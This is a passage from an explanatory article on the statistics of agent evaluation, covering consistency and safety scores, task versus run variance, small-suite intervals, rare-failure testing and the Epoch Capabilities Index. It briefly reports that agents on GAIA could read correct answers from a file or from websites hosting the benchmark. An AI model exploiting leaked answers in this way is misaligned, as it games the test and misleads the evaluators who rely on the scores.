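| 0 or 5 | 2/32 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 4 | 10/32 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 20/32 | 0.04 |

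The expected value is 0.0625 + 0.1125 + 0.025 = 0.2. In general, if $C$ is the true consistency, $K$ runs give an expected value of

$$C + \frac{1-C}{K}.$$

Undoing this for $K=5$ would lower a measured 0.55 to about 0.44 and a measured 0.87 to about 0.84. The ranking would stay the same because every agent had five runs. Princeton says the measure is meant to describe the observed runs, not to estimate the underlying probability, but a user cares about the next run.

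The published formula corrects a mistake in the preprint that four readers independently reported. The preprint's version gave a score of 0 to every task on which the five runs disagreed, so four successes out of five counted the same as an even split. Older articles therefore give lower consistency figures, from 30% to 75%, which aren't comparable with the current ones.

A larger problem is that the predictability score depends heavily on accuracy. An agent that claims 100% confidence every time has a Brier score equal to its success rate. The three most accurate agents on the dashboard succeed at 79% to 80% of their tasks and have Brier scores of 0.80 to 0.81. They would have scored about as well by always claiming 100% confidence, and about 0.84 by always claiming 80%. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but the predictability score isn't, and it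 makes up a third of the overall score.

### When different routes are a problem

Suppose an agent handles Jackson's refund twice. In the first run, it looks up Jackson's profile, then the reservation, and cancels the trip. In the second, it looks up the reservation before the profile, and Jackson gets the same refund. Both runs use the same actions, so they get full marks for the mix of actions. They score only 0.33 for the order of actions, because turning one sequence into the other takes two changes in three steps.

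The difference is harmless here, but the order would matter if the second run cancelled the trip before checking the fare rules, since a mistake would be hard to undo. Varied routes also make work harder to audit, and a bank may need to show that it handled every loan application in the same way. For a research question or a short story, trying different approaches is often an advantage, so Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving the action measures out where variety is useful. These measures make up one ninth of the overall score in the standard formula.

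A better test might check only the steps whose order matters. For a refund, these could be identifying the customer, checking the rules and getting approval before cancelling. However, someone would have to list these steps for every kind of task, while a program can compare two sequences without such a list.

### Keeping safety out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because a good average can hide rare disasters. An agent that deletes a customer's records shouldn't be able to make up for it by being consistent and well calibrated.

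But their separate safety score is also an average:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{safety}} = 1-(1-S_{\text{compliance}})(1-S_{\text{harm}}).$$

An agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. Most companies would much prefer the second agent, so reporting the number of severe violations separately would help. The study does this in its more detailed results for τ-bench, where recent models broke fewer rules and the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

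A small test can also miss rare harm. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of doing severe damage in each run, a test with five runs at each of 26 tasks, or 130 runs in total, would have a 27% chance of showing no severe damage.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps every measure separate instead of combining them into one score, and asks testers to set a minimum for each before the runs begin. An agent then can't offset rule violations with steady costs, and testers can't lower the minimums after seeing the results. The hard part is choosing the minimums, which depend on how serious a mistake would be and whether a person checks the work.

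### How far two benchmarks reach

The study calls slow progress in reliability an "industry-wide plateau". The models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had similar results, which is some evidence that the problem isn't specific to one company. But the study includes no Chinese or open-weight models and uses only one scaffold per benchmark. Both benchmarks also differ from most paid work, because GAIA's questions have short answers and the τ-bench tasks all involve one airline.

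GAIA also had technical problems. Before the final version of the study, the team found that agents could read the correct answers in a file or find them on websites that host the benchmark. A missing software component had also made every task with an Excel file fail. The team fixed these problems, but such faults can affect consistency, since an agent that can never open a file will fail the same way every time.

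It's also hard to say whether reliability has improved slowly, because accuracy and reliability are on different scales. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and all 15 agents already score at least 0.84 on it, so it has little room to rise. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version with 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

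They also discuss the objection that agents will become reliable once they are accurate enough, since an agent that never fails is consistent by definition. But they think accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes work without human supervision, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can accept far more failures.

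Li and colleagues' results cover newer models and don't look like a plateau. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 70 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs, and Claude Opus 5 passed 241. Part of this increase comes from higher accuracy, since the average success rate rose from 32% to 66.5%. Higher accuracy can't explain the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, because the number of tasks passed every time rose from 82 to 231 while the average success rate fell. Astra also failed more consistently, with 147 tasks it never passed, up from 67 for Sol.

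This is only one more benchmark, and it doesn't test rewording, tool faults or stated confidence. Many agents also gave little sign that something had gone wrong. In 81% of a sample of about 80,000 failed runs by 12 models, the agent had made a change with its tools and ended the conversation normally.

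## How many tasks and runs does a fair comparison need?

Li and colleagues ran each model more than 10,000 times. Most testers can do far fewer runs, so they must choose between trying many tasks once and trying fewer tasks repeatedly. That choice affects how large a gap between two agents' scores could arise by chance.

### Chance in the tasks and in the runs

A score depends partly on which tasks the tester happened to draw and partly on how each run happened to go. With $T$ randomly drawn tasks and $K$ runs at each, the variance of an agent's average score is

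$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat S) = \frac{1}{T}\left(V_{\text{task}} + \frac{V_{\text{run}}}{K}\right).$$

$V_{\text{task}}$ is the variance between tasks of $p_t$, the agent's chance of success on task $t$. $V_{\text{run}}$ is the variance of a single run's outcome, $p_t(1-p_t)$, averaged over tasks. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the usual source for this formula, and Milletarì and Kundu derive the same one for agents.

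The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for three agents that average 60% on a suite of 100 tasks.

| Agent's chance of success | $V_{\text{task}}$ | $V_{\text{run}}$ | 1 run per task | 5 runs per task | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% at every task | 0 | 0.24 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 90% at half the tasks, 30% at the rest | 0.09 | 0.15 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 100% at 60% of tasks, 0% at the rest | 0.24 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

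With one run per task, all three agents have the same standard error, and a tester can't tell from the results which kind of agent is being tested. Running each task five times cuts the error by more than half for the first agent but doesn't reduce it for the third. A tester who counted the 500 runs as 500 independent results would report a standard error of 2.2 points for all three agents, which is less than half the true error for the third.

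For a fixed total number of runs, new tasks reduce the error at least as much as repeats. For the second agent, one run at each of 500 tasks gives a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.5 for five runs at each of 100 tasks. But new tasks can be expensive to write. If a task costs $C_{\text{task}}$ to create and a run costs $C_{\text{run}}$, the most precise score for the money comes from about

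$$K = \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{task}}}{C_{\text{run}}}\cdot\frac{V_{\text{run}}}{V_{\text{task}}}}$$

runs per task. At $50 per task and $2 per run, that is six or seven runs for the second agent. A tester who has plenty of unused tasks should run each of them once, unless the aim is to measure pass^k or something else that requires repeats. A tester who can't add tasks should buy runs until $V_{\text{run}}/K$ is small compared with $V_{\text{task}}$. Neither purchase corrects an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

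$V_{\text{task}}$ matters only if the tester wants to know about tasks outside the suite. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The third agent's benchmark accuracy is 60% with no error, but its generalized accuracy could easily be 52% or 68%.

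### 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies when the same agent is run repeatedly. They tested three open-weight models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, and ran each of these 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. In one configuration, Qwen3-32B's scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation across runs was between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points.

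Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the noise. In one pair of temperature-zero runs, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens and then worded its reasoning slightly differently. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. A lower temperature can also change the agent's ability, as when DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it can turn tasks an agent sometimes solves into tasks it always or never solves. This moves variance from $V_{\text{run}}$, which repeated runs can reduce, to $V_{\text{task}}$, which they can't.

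Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester needs nine passes through the benchmark per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 passes for a 1-point improvement. These numbers treat the 500 tasks as fixed. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in the other scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for one pass, so about half the variance must come from the choice of tasks. Ten passes, or 5,000 runs, would lower the error only to about 1.6 points, whereas running 5,000 different tasks once each would lower it to 0.7.

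*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting this split as an intraclass correlation, which is $V_{\text{task}}/(V_{\text{task}}+V_{\text{run}})$. A value near 1 means repeated runs of the same tasks would add little. The value for DeepSWE-preview here is about 0.5.

Scores on smaller suites are noisier. On the 60 tasks in *AgBench* (2026), three runs of the same setup differed by up to six successes, or 10 points. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) has 24 tasks and runs each once per condition, so each task counts for 4.2 points, and a score of 50% has a standard error of about 10 points. Across the four tasks in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores, more than all the differences between configurations.

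### Two agents on the same tasks

A comparison is more precise if both agents attempt the same tasks, because a hard task then lowers both scores. The invented results below come from each agent attempting each of 100 tasks once.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 48 | 12 |
| A fails | 4 | 36 |

Agent A scores 60% and agent B 52%. If they had attempted different tasks, the standard error of the 8-point difference would be 7.0 points. With the same tasks, the 84 on which they agree contribute nothing to the difference, and the error falls to

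$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 + 0.04 - 0.08^2}{100}} = 3.9 \text{ points}.$$

This calculation needs each agent's result on each task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) notes that most benchmarks don't publish these results, so readers of a leaderboard often have to use the larger error.

With $K$ runs per task, the variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat S_A-\hat S_B)=\frac{1}{T}\left(V_{\text{diff}}+\frac{V_{\text{run},A}+V_{\text{run},B}}{K}\right),$$

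where $V_{\text{diff}}$ is the variance between tasks of the gap in the agents' chances of success. If the agents find the same tasks hard, $V_{\text{diff}}$ can be close to zero even when $V_{\text{task}}$ is large for each of them. For example, agent A might succeed 90% of the time on half of 100 tasks and 30% on the rest, and agent B might be exactly 5 points worse on every task. $V_{\text{diff}}$ is then zero, and ten runs per task are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

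Repeated runs therefore help more in a comparison than the formula for one agent suggests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that for most pairs of models, the noise from the runs exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. When two versions of a model trained from the same starting point were compared on SWE-bench Verified, the error from the tasks was about a sixth as large as the error from the runs. Averaging results over five training checkpoints raised the difference between the two versions from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

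Wang's rule of thumb for one run per task is that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/T}$. For two agents that each pass about 45% of the 122 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, the standard error is 4.5 points. Gemini 4 Carbon led Claude Opus 5.5 there by 2.5 points, which could easily be chance.

To plan a test, a tester can turn the formula around. Detecting a true difference $\delta$ with 80% probability, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes

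$$T = \frac{7.85}{\delta^2}\left(V_{\text{diff}}+\frac{V_{\text{run},A}+V_{\text{run},B}}{K}\right)$$

tasks. Miller works out that a 3-point difference needs 969 questions even without any noise from the runs, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. That calculation contains a slip. Its assumptions imply a $V_{\text{diff}}$ of 1/12 rather than 1/9, which lowers the answer to 727. Few agent tests have even that many tasks.

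### Tasks that share a source

All these formulas assume that the tester drew each task independently. The 18 machining jobs in Agents' Last Exam break this assumption, because an agent that can do one of them can probably do most of the others. Survey statisticians call such a group a cluster. If each cluster has $m$ tasks, and the correlation between results in the same cluster is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

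$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured $\rho$ for two benchmarks. It was 0.74 for maths problems generated from templates. The score on 100 of these problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each came from a different template, but 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. For SWE-bench Verified, with each code repository as a cluster, $\rho$ was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories were only as informative as about 26 chosen at random.

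Nobody has published $\rho$ for the machining jobs. The 18 jobs would be equivalent to 1.3 independent tasks if $\rho$ were 0.74, and to about 11 if it were 0.04.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the test results. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors. But the method needs many clusters. When Qiu tried a related method on SWE-bench tasks from two repositories, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. With one repository they never did, because the differences between repositories can't be estimated from just one. Qiu instead took $\rho$ from other agents' published results and used it to widen the ordinary intervals, which then contained the true score about 95% of the time. Results from as few as three earlier agents were enough to plan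 a test for a typical new one.

### When the suite is small

Miller's intervals also rely on the average score being approximately normally distributed, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large suites. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects that specialised tests are often too small for this approximation. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true score 92.5% of the time.

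That is a modest error, but it gets worse near the ends of the scale. An agent that passes all of 20 tasks gets an interval of 100% ± 0. One that passes 18 gets 77% to 103%. The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

$$\frac{\hat S+\frac{z^2}{2T}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat S(1-\hat S)}{T}+\frac{z^2}{4T^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{T}}, \qquad z=1.96.$$

The Wilson interval is 84% to 100% for the first agent and 70% to 97% for the second. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and updates on the results. The Wilson formula is for independent tasks with one run each. For small suites with clusters, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave reliable intervals in their simulations. The Bayesian method had an advantage because they drew the true success rates from the distribution it assumed. It still performed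 reasonably well when they changed that distribution.

Small numbers also affect the paired example above. Its 8-point difference is just over two standard errors, so it is significant under the normal approximation. But the agents' results differed on only 16 tasks, with agent A doing better on 12 and worse on 4. Sixteen fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time, so the evidence for agent A is weaker than the normal approximation implies.

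Miller largely agrees with Bowyer and colleagues about tests with thousands of questions. Most agent tests have a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, so the objection matters more for agents than for the question tests Miller had in mind.

### Showing that failures are rare

Demonstrating high reliability takes many runs. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9% chance of completing 300 independent runs without a failure. After 300 clean runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, ruling out a failure rate of $q$ takes about $3/q$ clean runs.

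| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at $2 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $58 |
| 1% | 299 | $598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $59,912 |

The runs in the last row cost more than all the runs behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and they cover only one agent. Rabanser and colleagues think some unsupervised work needs a success rate of 99.999%, which would take about 300,000 runs without a failure to confirm. A single failure raises the number of runs needed. With one failure, a tester needs 473 runs to show that the failure rate is below 1%.

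The runs have to be sampled independently from all the work the claim covers. If an airline's agent handles one customer's refund 300 times without a mistake, we still know little about how often it fails with other customers. To make a claim about the airline's requests in general, we need to test the agent on 300 requests drawn at random from all of them.

The grader has to be nearly perfect too. If it wrongly rejects 1% of good runs, an agent that never fails has only a 5% chance of passing 300 runs in a row. People can recheck the few runs that fail, but if the grader sometimes accepts bad runs, they would have to recheck every run that passed.

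### Running part of a test

Developers who test every new version of an agent often want to run fewer tasks. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. A task that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't help rank them. On seven benchmarks, this rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking. Across the benchmarks, the rank correlation with the full test averaged 0.93 to 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. Predictions of the full score were much less reliable, especially for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold.

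A random subset of the same size often did about as well. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, both methods had an average rank correlation of 0.98. The rule's advantage is that it avoids unlucky random draws, which produced correlations as low as 0.54 on the web test Online Mind2Web. But the rule can leave very few tasks, since only four of the 65 in SciCode fell in the middle range. It also requires running at least five to ten agents on the full test first, and a sudden jump in ability can make the chosen tasks too easy. Because the rule removes tasks that nearly every agent passes, a developer wouldn't notice if a new version started failing them.

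An alternative is adaptive testing, in which a program chooses each task based on the agent's results so far. It uses item response theory, a statistical model of ability and difficulty, and in its simplest form picks the task for which the agent's estimated chance of passing is closest to 50%. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compared this with other methods on a data-analysis agent at Meta. The full test had 519 questions and took about three hours. The study used 287 past runs of the test to set up the methods and 287 later runs to check them. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in estimating the full-test score.

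| Questions asked | Random | Fixed set across difficulties | Simple adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.22 | 5.51 | 9.79 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 |

With 20 questions, simple adaptive testing was less accurate than choosing questions at random. A version that models several abilities at once was more accurate than random choice at every test size, with an error of 1.03 points at 200 questions. These errors are measured against the full score from the same run, so they exclude variation between repeated runs. She and Lin also tried reusing old results for questions whose outcome rarely changed, but this was less accurate than asking a similar number of randomly chosen questions.

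Meta deployed the fixed set, even though the best adaptive method was more accurate. An adaptive test has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question, while a fixed set can run in parallel and lets developers compare versions question by question. The set also worked for five other families of agents without recalibration. *DeltaSelect* (2026) takes a similar approach for coding agents and chooses a fixed set that fits a dollar budget.

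Another way to use fewer runs is to keep every task but repeat only the unpredictable ones. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, gives four runs to each of the 23 tasks with the most variable scores and one run to each of the other 19. The overall score varied less with these 111 runs than with 126 runs spread evenly across the tasks. A different agent may be unpredictable on different tasks, though, so the same allocation may not suit it.

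She and Lin recommend recalibrating a reduced test after any major change to the agent and running the full test from time to time. Many developers run these tests to find out whether a new version has become worse, but She and Lin didn't measure how often a reduced test misses this.

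## Can results from many benchmarks be put on one scale?

A developer can compare versions of an agent on the same test until they all score near 100%. Benchmarks typically reach that point within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results. New benchmarks then replace them, and few models are tested on both, so the leading models of 2023 and 2026 may have no useful test in common.

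Averaging each model's available scores doesn't put models on one scale, because they may have taken different tests. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock version of a US mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems, for an average of 48.5%. A model that took only the contest and scored 60% would have a higher average, even though it did worse on the only test both took. An average also gives a point on an easy test the same weight as a point on a hard one.

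### From a score to an ability

Item response theory, which the adaptive tests at Meta also used, estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. In a common version, the probability of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-d)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the test taker's ability, $d$ is the difficulty and $\alpha$ is the slope. This S-shaped curve is called the logistic function. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. With a slope of 1, it changes as follows.

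| Ability minus difficulty | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Suppose a model scores 73% on a test with difficulty 1 and slope 1. Solving the formula for ability gives

$$\theta = d + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1 + \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} = 2.$$

On a test with difficulty 3 and the same slope, the model is one unit below the difficulty, so it should score 27%.

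On this scale, the same gain in percentage points can represent different gains in ability. Going from 50% to 60% takes 0.4 units of ability, while going from 88% to 98% takes 1.9. Saturated tests are uninformative because the curve flattens near 100%. On 100 questions of equal difficulty, a model that scores 50% has a standard error of 5 points, which corresponds to 0.2 units. At 98%, the standard error is only 1.4 points, but this corresponds to 0.7 units.

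The slope determines how sharply a test separates models. A model one unit above the test's difficulty scores 73% with a slope of 1 and 88% with a slope of 2. For a whole benchmark, the slope depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that 1,000 questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences, but only between models near that level. Questions of very different difficulty cover a wider range, but there are fewer of them at each level, so the results are noisier.

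### Linking tests through shared models

Nobody knows in advance how difficult each test is, but testers can infer this from the scores of models run on more than one test. In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 1.

| Model | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 27% |
| Q | 50% | not tested |
| R | not tested | 50% |

Model P's ability is one unit above the difficulty of test A and one unit below that of test B, so B is two units harder than A. Model Q scored 50% on A and model R scored 50% on B, so each model's ability equals the difficulty of the test it took. R is therefore two units ahead of Q, even though they have no test in common. R should score 88% on A, and Q should score 12% on B.

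Without P, any gap between Q and R would fit the results equally well. P's scores also need to be well away from 0% and 100%. If P had scored 98% on test A, a score one percentage point higher would have changed the estimated gap between the tests by 0.7 units. If the slopes are also unknown, testers need at least two shared models of different ability.

The method assumes that the gap in difficulty between two tests is the same for every model. The manual for the statistics software Stata lists a related property called invariance. If the statistical model fits the data exactly, estimates of ability don't depend on which questions people answered. Contamination makes the gap differ between models. If P had seen some of test A's answers and would otherwise have scored 50%, test B is really only one unit harder than test A. R's lead over Q is then one unit instead of two, even though neither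 Q's nor R's score was contaminated.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Because few benchmarks publish results for each question, they treated each benchmark as one question and used its average score in place of $p$. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

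A program then searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. Many solutions fit equally well, since adding 5 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change any prediction. To pick one, the team set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, to 0 and its slope to 1. The resulting model accounts for 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

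| Model | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 |

The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or less than five months of progress at that rate. Estimates for the hardest benchmarks are less reliable because hardly any model did well on them, so most of the data come from the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated how hard these benchmarks are.

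A long series of ability estimates also lets researchers study what drives progress. Using three families of Llama models, Ho and colleagues estimated that ability rises by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. Among the best models, ability at a given amount of compute rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of about $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ each year. This factor is very rough, because the three families have only four models each and the estimates ranged from 1 to 50.

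Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some Google DeepMind researchers worked on it, but Epoch AI owns the index. The ECI uses different units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every new result changes the whole fit, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

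The scores have considerable uncertainty. In one set of Epoch AI's estimates, o3 scored 147.1 with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 with an interval of 142.6 to 147.3. Overlapping intervals don't show which model is better, partly because an error in the estimated difficulty of a benchmark used for both models affects both scores. Epoch AI has since adopted a Bayesian method. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this method gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

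METR has its own index, called MCI, and Anthropic has one called AECI. MCI appears in a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which also reports on time horizons.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the best models' abilities and found that the slope rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. Epoch AI later reported that the ECI of the best models had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. METR found that progress on Anthropic's index had sped up more recently, by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check METR's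 conclusions about the causes because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that none of these scales can show how fast ability is growing. That would require a unit near the bottom of the scale to be the same amount of ability as a unit near the top, which is only an assumption built into the logistic curve. The choice of zero and the size of the unit don't matter. Multiplying every ability by 20, for example, would multiply both slopes by 20 and leave their ratio at 1.95.

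Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve. On the straight line, going from 88% to 98% is the same improvement as going from 50% to 60%, but on the logistic curve it is nearly five times as large. If each benchmark could have a rising curve of any shape, a scale on which successive best models scored 1, 2, 3, 4 would fit as well as one on which they scored 1, 2, 4, 8, because both put the models in the same order. Progress would appear to accelerate only on the second scale.

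Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it acknowledges that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the score. Lewis concedes that the choice of curve matters little for the broad picture, since a model's ECI and its rank correlate at about 0.97.

He is more worried that the tests changed at the same time as the models. Suppose the best models gain 1 unit a year in coding and 0.5 in everything else, and the index is a weighted average of the two. If coding makes up 20% of the tests, the index rises by 0.6 a year. If new benchmarks raise that share to 80%, the index rises by 0.9 a year, even though progress has not sped up in either category. Many new benchmarks from 2024 onwards covered maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. By Lewis's calculation,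 the slopes of these new benchmarks are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four metrics: the ECI, a maths index and METR's time horizon, which measures difficulty by how long a task takes people. Lewis thinks all three may have the same flaw, because each combines older, easier tests with newer, harder ones that have steeper slopes. The fourth metric, WeirdML, did not show strong evidence of a speed-up, which fits his explanation because it is a single benchmark. But one benchmark is little evidence either way, and Lewis calls his own case far from conclusive.

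Ho and colleagues checked their trend by refitting it 100 times with benchmarks dropped at random, and the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the fits. This suggests that the trend doesn't depend heavily on any single benchmark. It doesn't answer Lewis's objection, because a random selection usually keeps the same shift towards maths and coding. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting acceleration also gave a false positive in 38% of simulations with steady progress.

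Louis Zhu's economic study *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) shows how much the spacing can matter. Zhu used a similar ability scale to calculate how fast AI prices are falling after adjusting for quality, and got 0.73 log points a year, a fall of about half. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the order of the models (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the rate of price decline by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the original figure.

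The index therefore supports the claim that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5 much more strongly than the claim that progress doubled its speed in 2024. A real speed-up is plausible because of the arrival of reasoning models, but the estimate of its size depends on which tests are included and which curve is fitted.

### How much one number can explain

The 86% fit overstates how well a single dimension of ability explains the scores. Part of the variation comes from some benchmarks being harder than others, and the benchmark difficulties account for that part however many kinds of ability there are. A fairer check is how well the index predicts differences between models on the same benchmark. It explains 71% of that variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40.

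Even these numbers depend on comparing models of very different strength. Suppose general ability varies across models with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and models' particular strengths and weaknesses in each field add variation with a standard deviation of 0.4. General ability then explains 1 / (1 + 0.16) = 86% of the variation between models in a field. Among the leading models of one month, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 0.2, and it would explain 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 20%. Buyers usually choose between leading models, so the index may be least useful for the comparison they care about.

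The errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general ability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests how well models work out where a photo was taken, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which two factors explained most of the variation. The first was close to their measure of general ability. The second, nicknamed "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and maths.

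Two models with the same index can therefore perform very differently at a particular job. For example, two models might both have a general ability of 2, but one has a coding ability of 3 and the other has a coding ability of 1. On a coding test with difficulty 2 and slope 1, the first should score 73% and the second 27%.

Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity, and they suggest trying several. Meta's adaptive tests were more accurate with several abilities, but Meta had results for each question, while the ECI is calculated from a sparse table of averages. Epoch AI's partial solution is to use separate indexes for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on maths benchmarks as a typical model with a general index of 160. A model gets an index for a field only if it scores between 5% and 95% on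 at least two benchmarks in that field, so many models have none.

### What goes into the index

An index can't correct a bias that most of its benchmarks share. Most of the paper's 38 benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and Ho and colleagues say their selection probably leans towards fields such as maths and reasoning. To look for signs that developers train for popular tests, the team compared benchmarks on which major developers had reported results with those on which they hadn't. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the first group, a difference equal to between two and three months of progress and small enough to be chance. The comparison wouldn't detect training that raised scores on both groups.

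The scores also come from different scaffolds and budgets. When Ho and colleagues had several results for one model on one benchmark, they used the highest, which favours models that many people have tested.

Epoch AI's formula requires a score between 0 and 1, which an expert could supply instead of a machine, but few expert-graded results cover many models. METR's November update included some work that calls for judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In an index, such a result would show that the test's difficulty is well above the models' ability, but not how far above.

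Predictions about real work based on a common scale can be far off. Naam (2026) found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons extrapolated from the ECI were 33 and 41 times as long as those OpenAI and Google, respectively, reported from inside their companies.

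## How is ability on long tasks measured?

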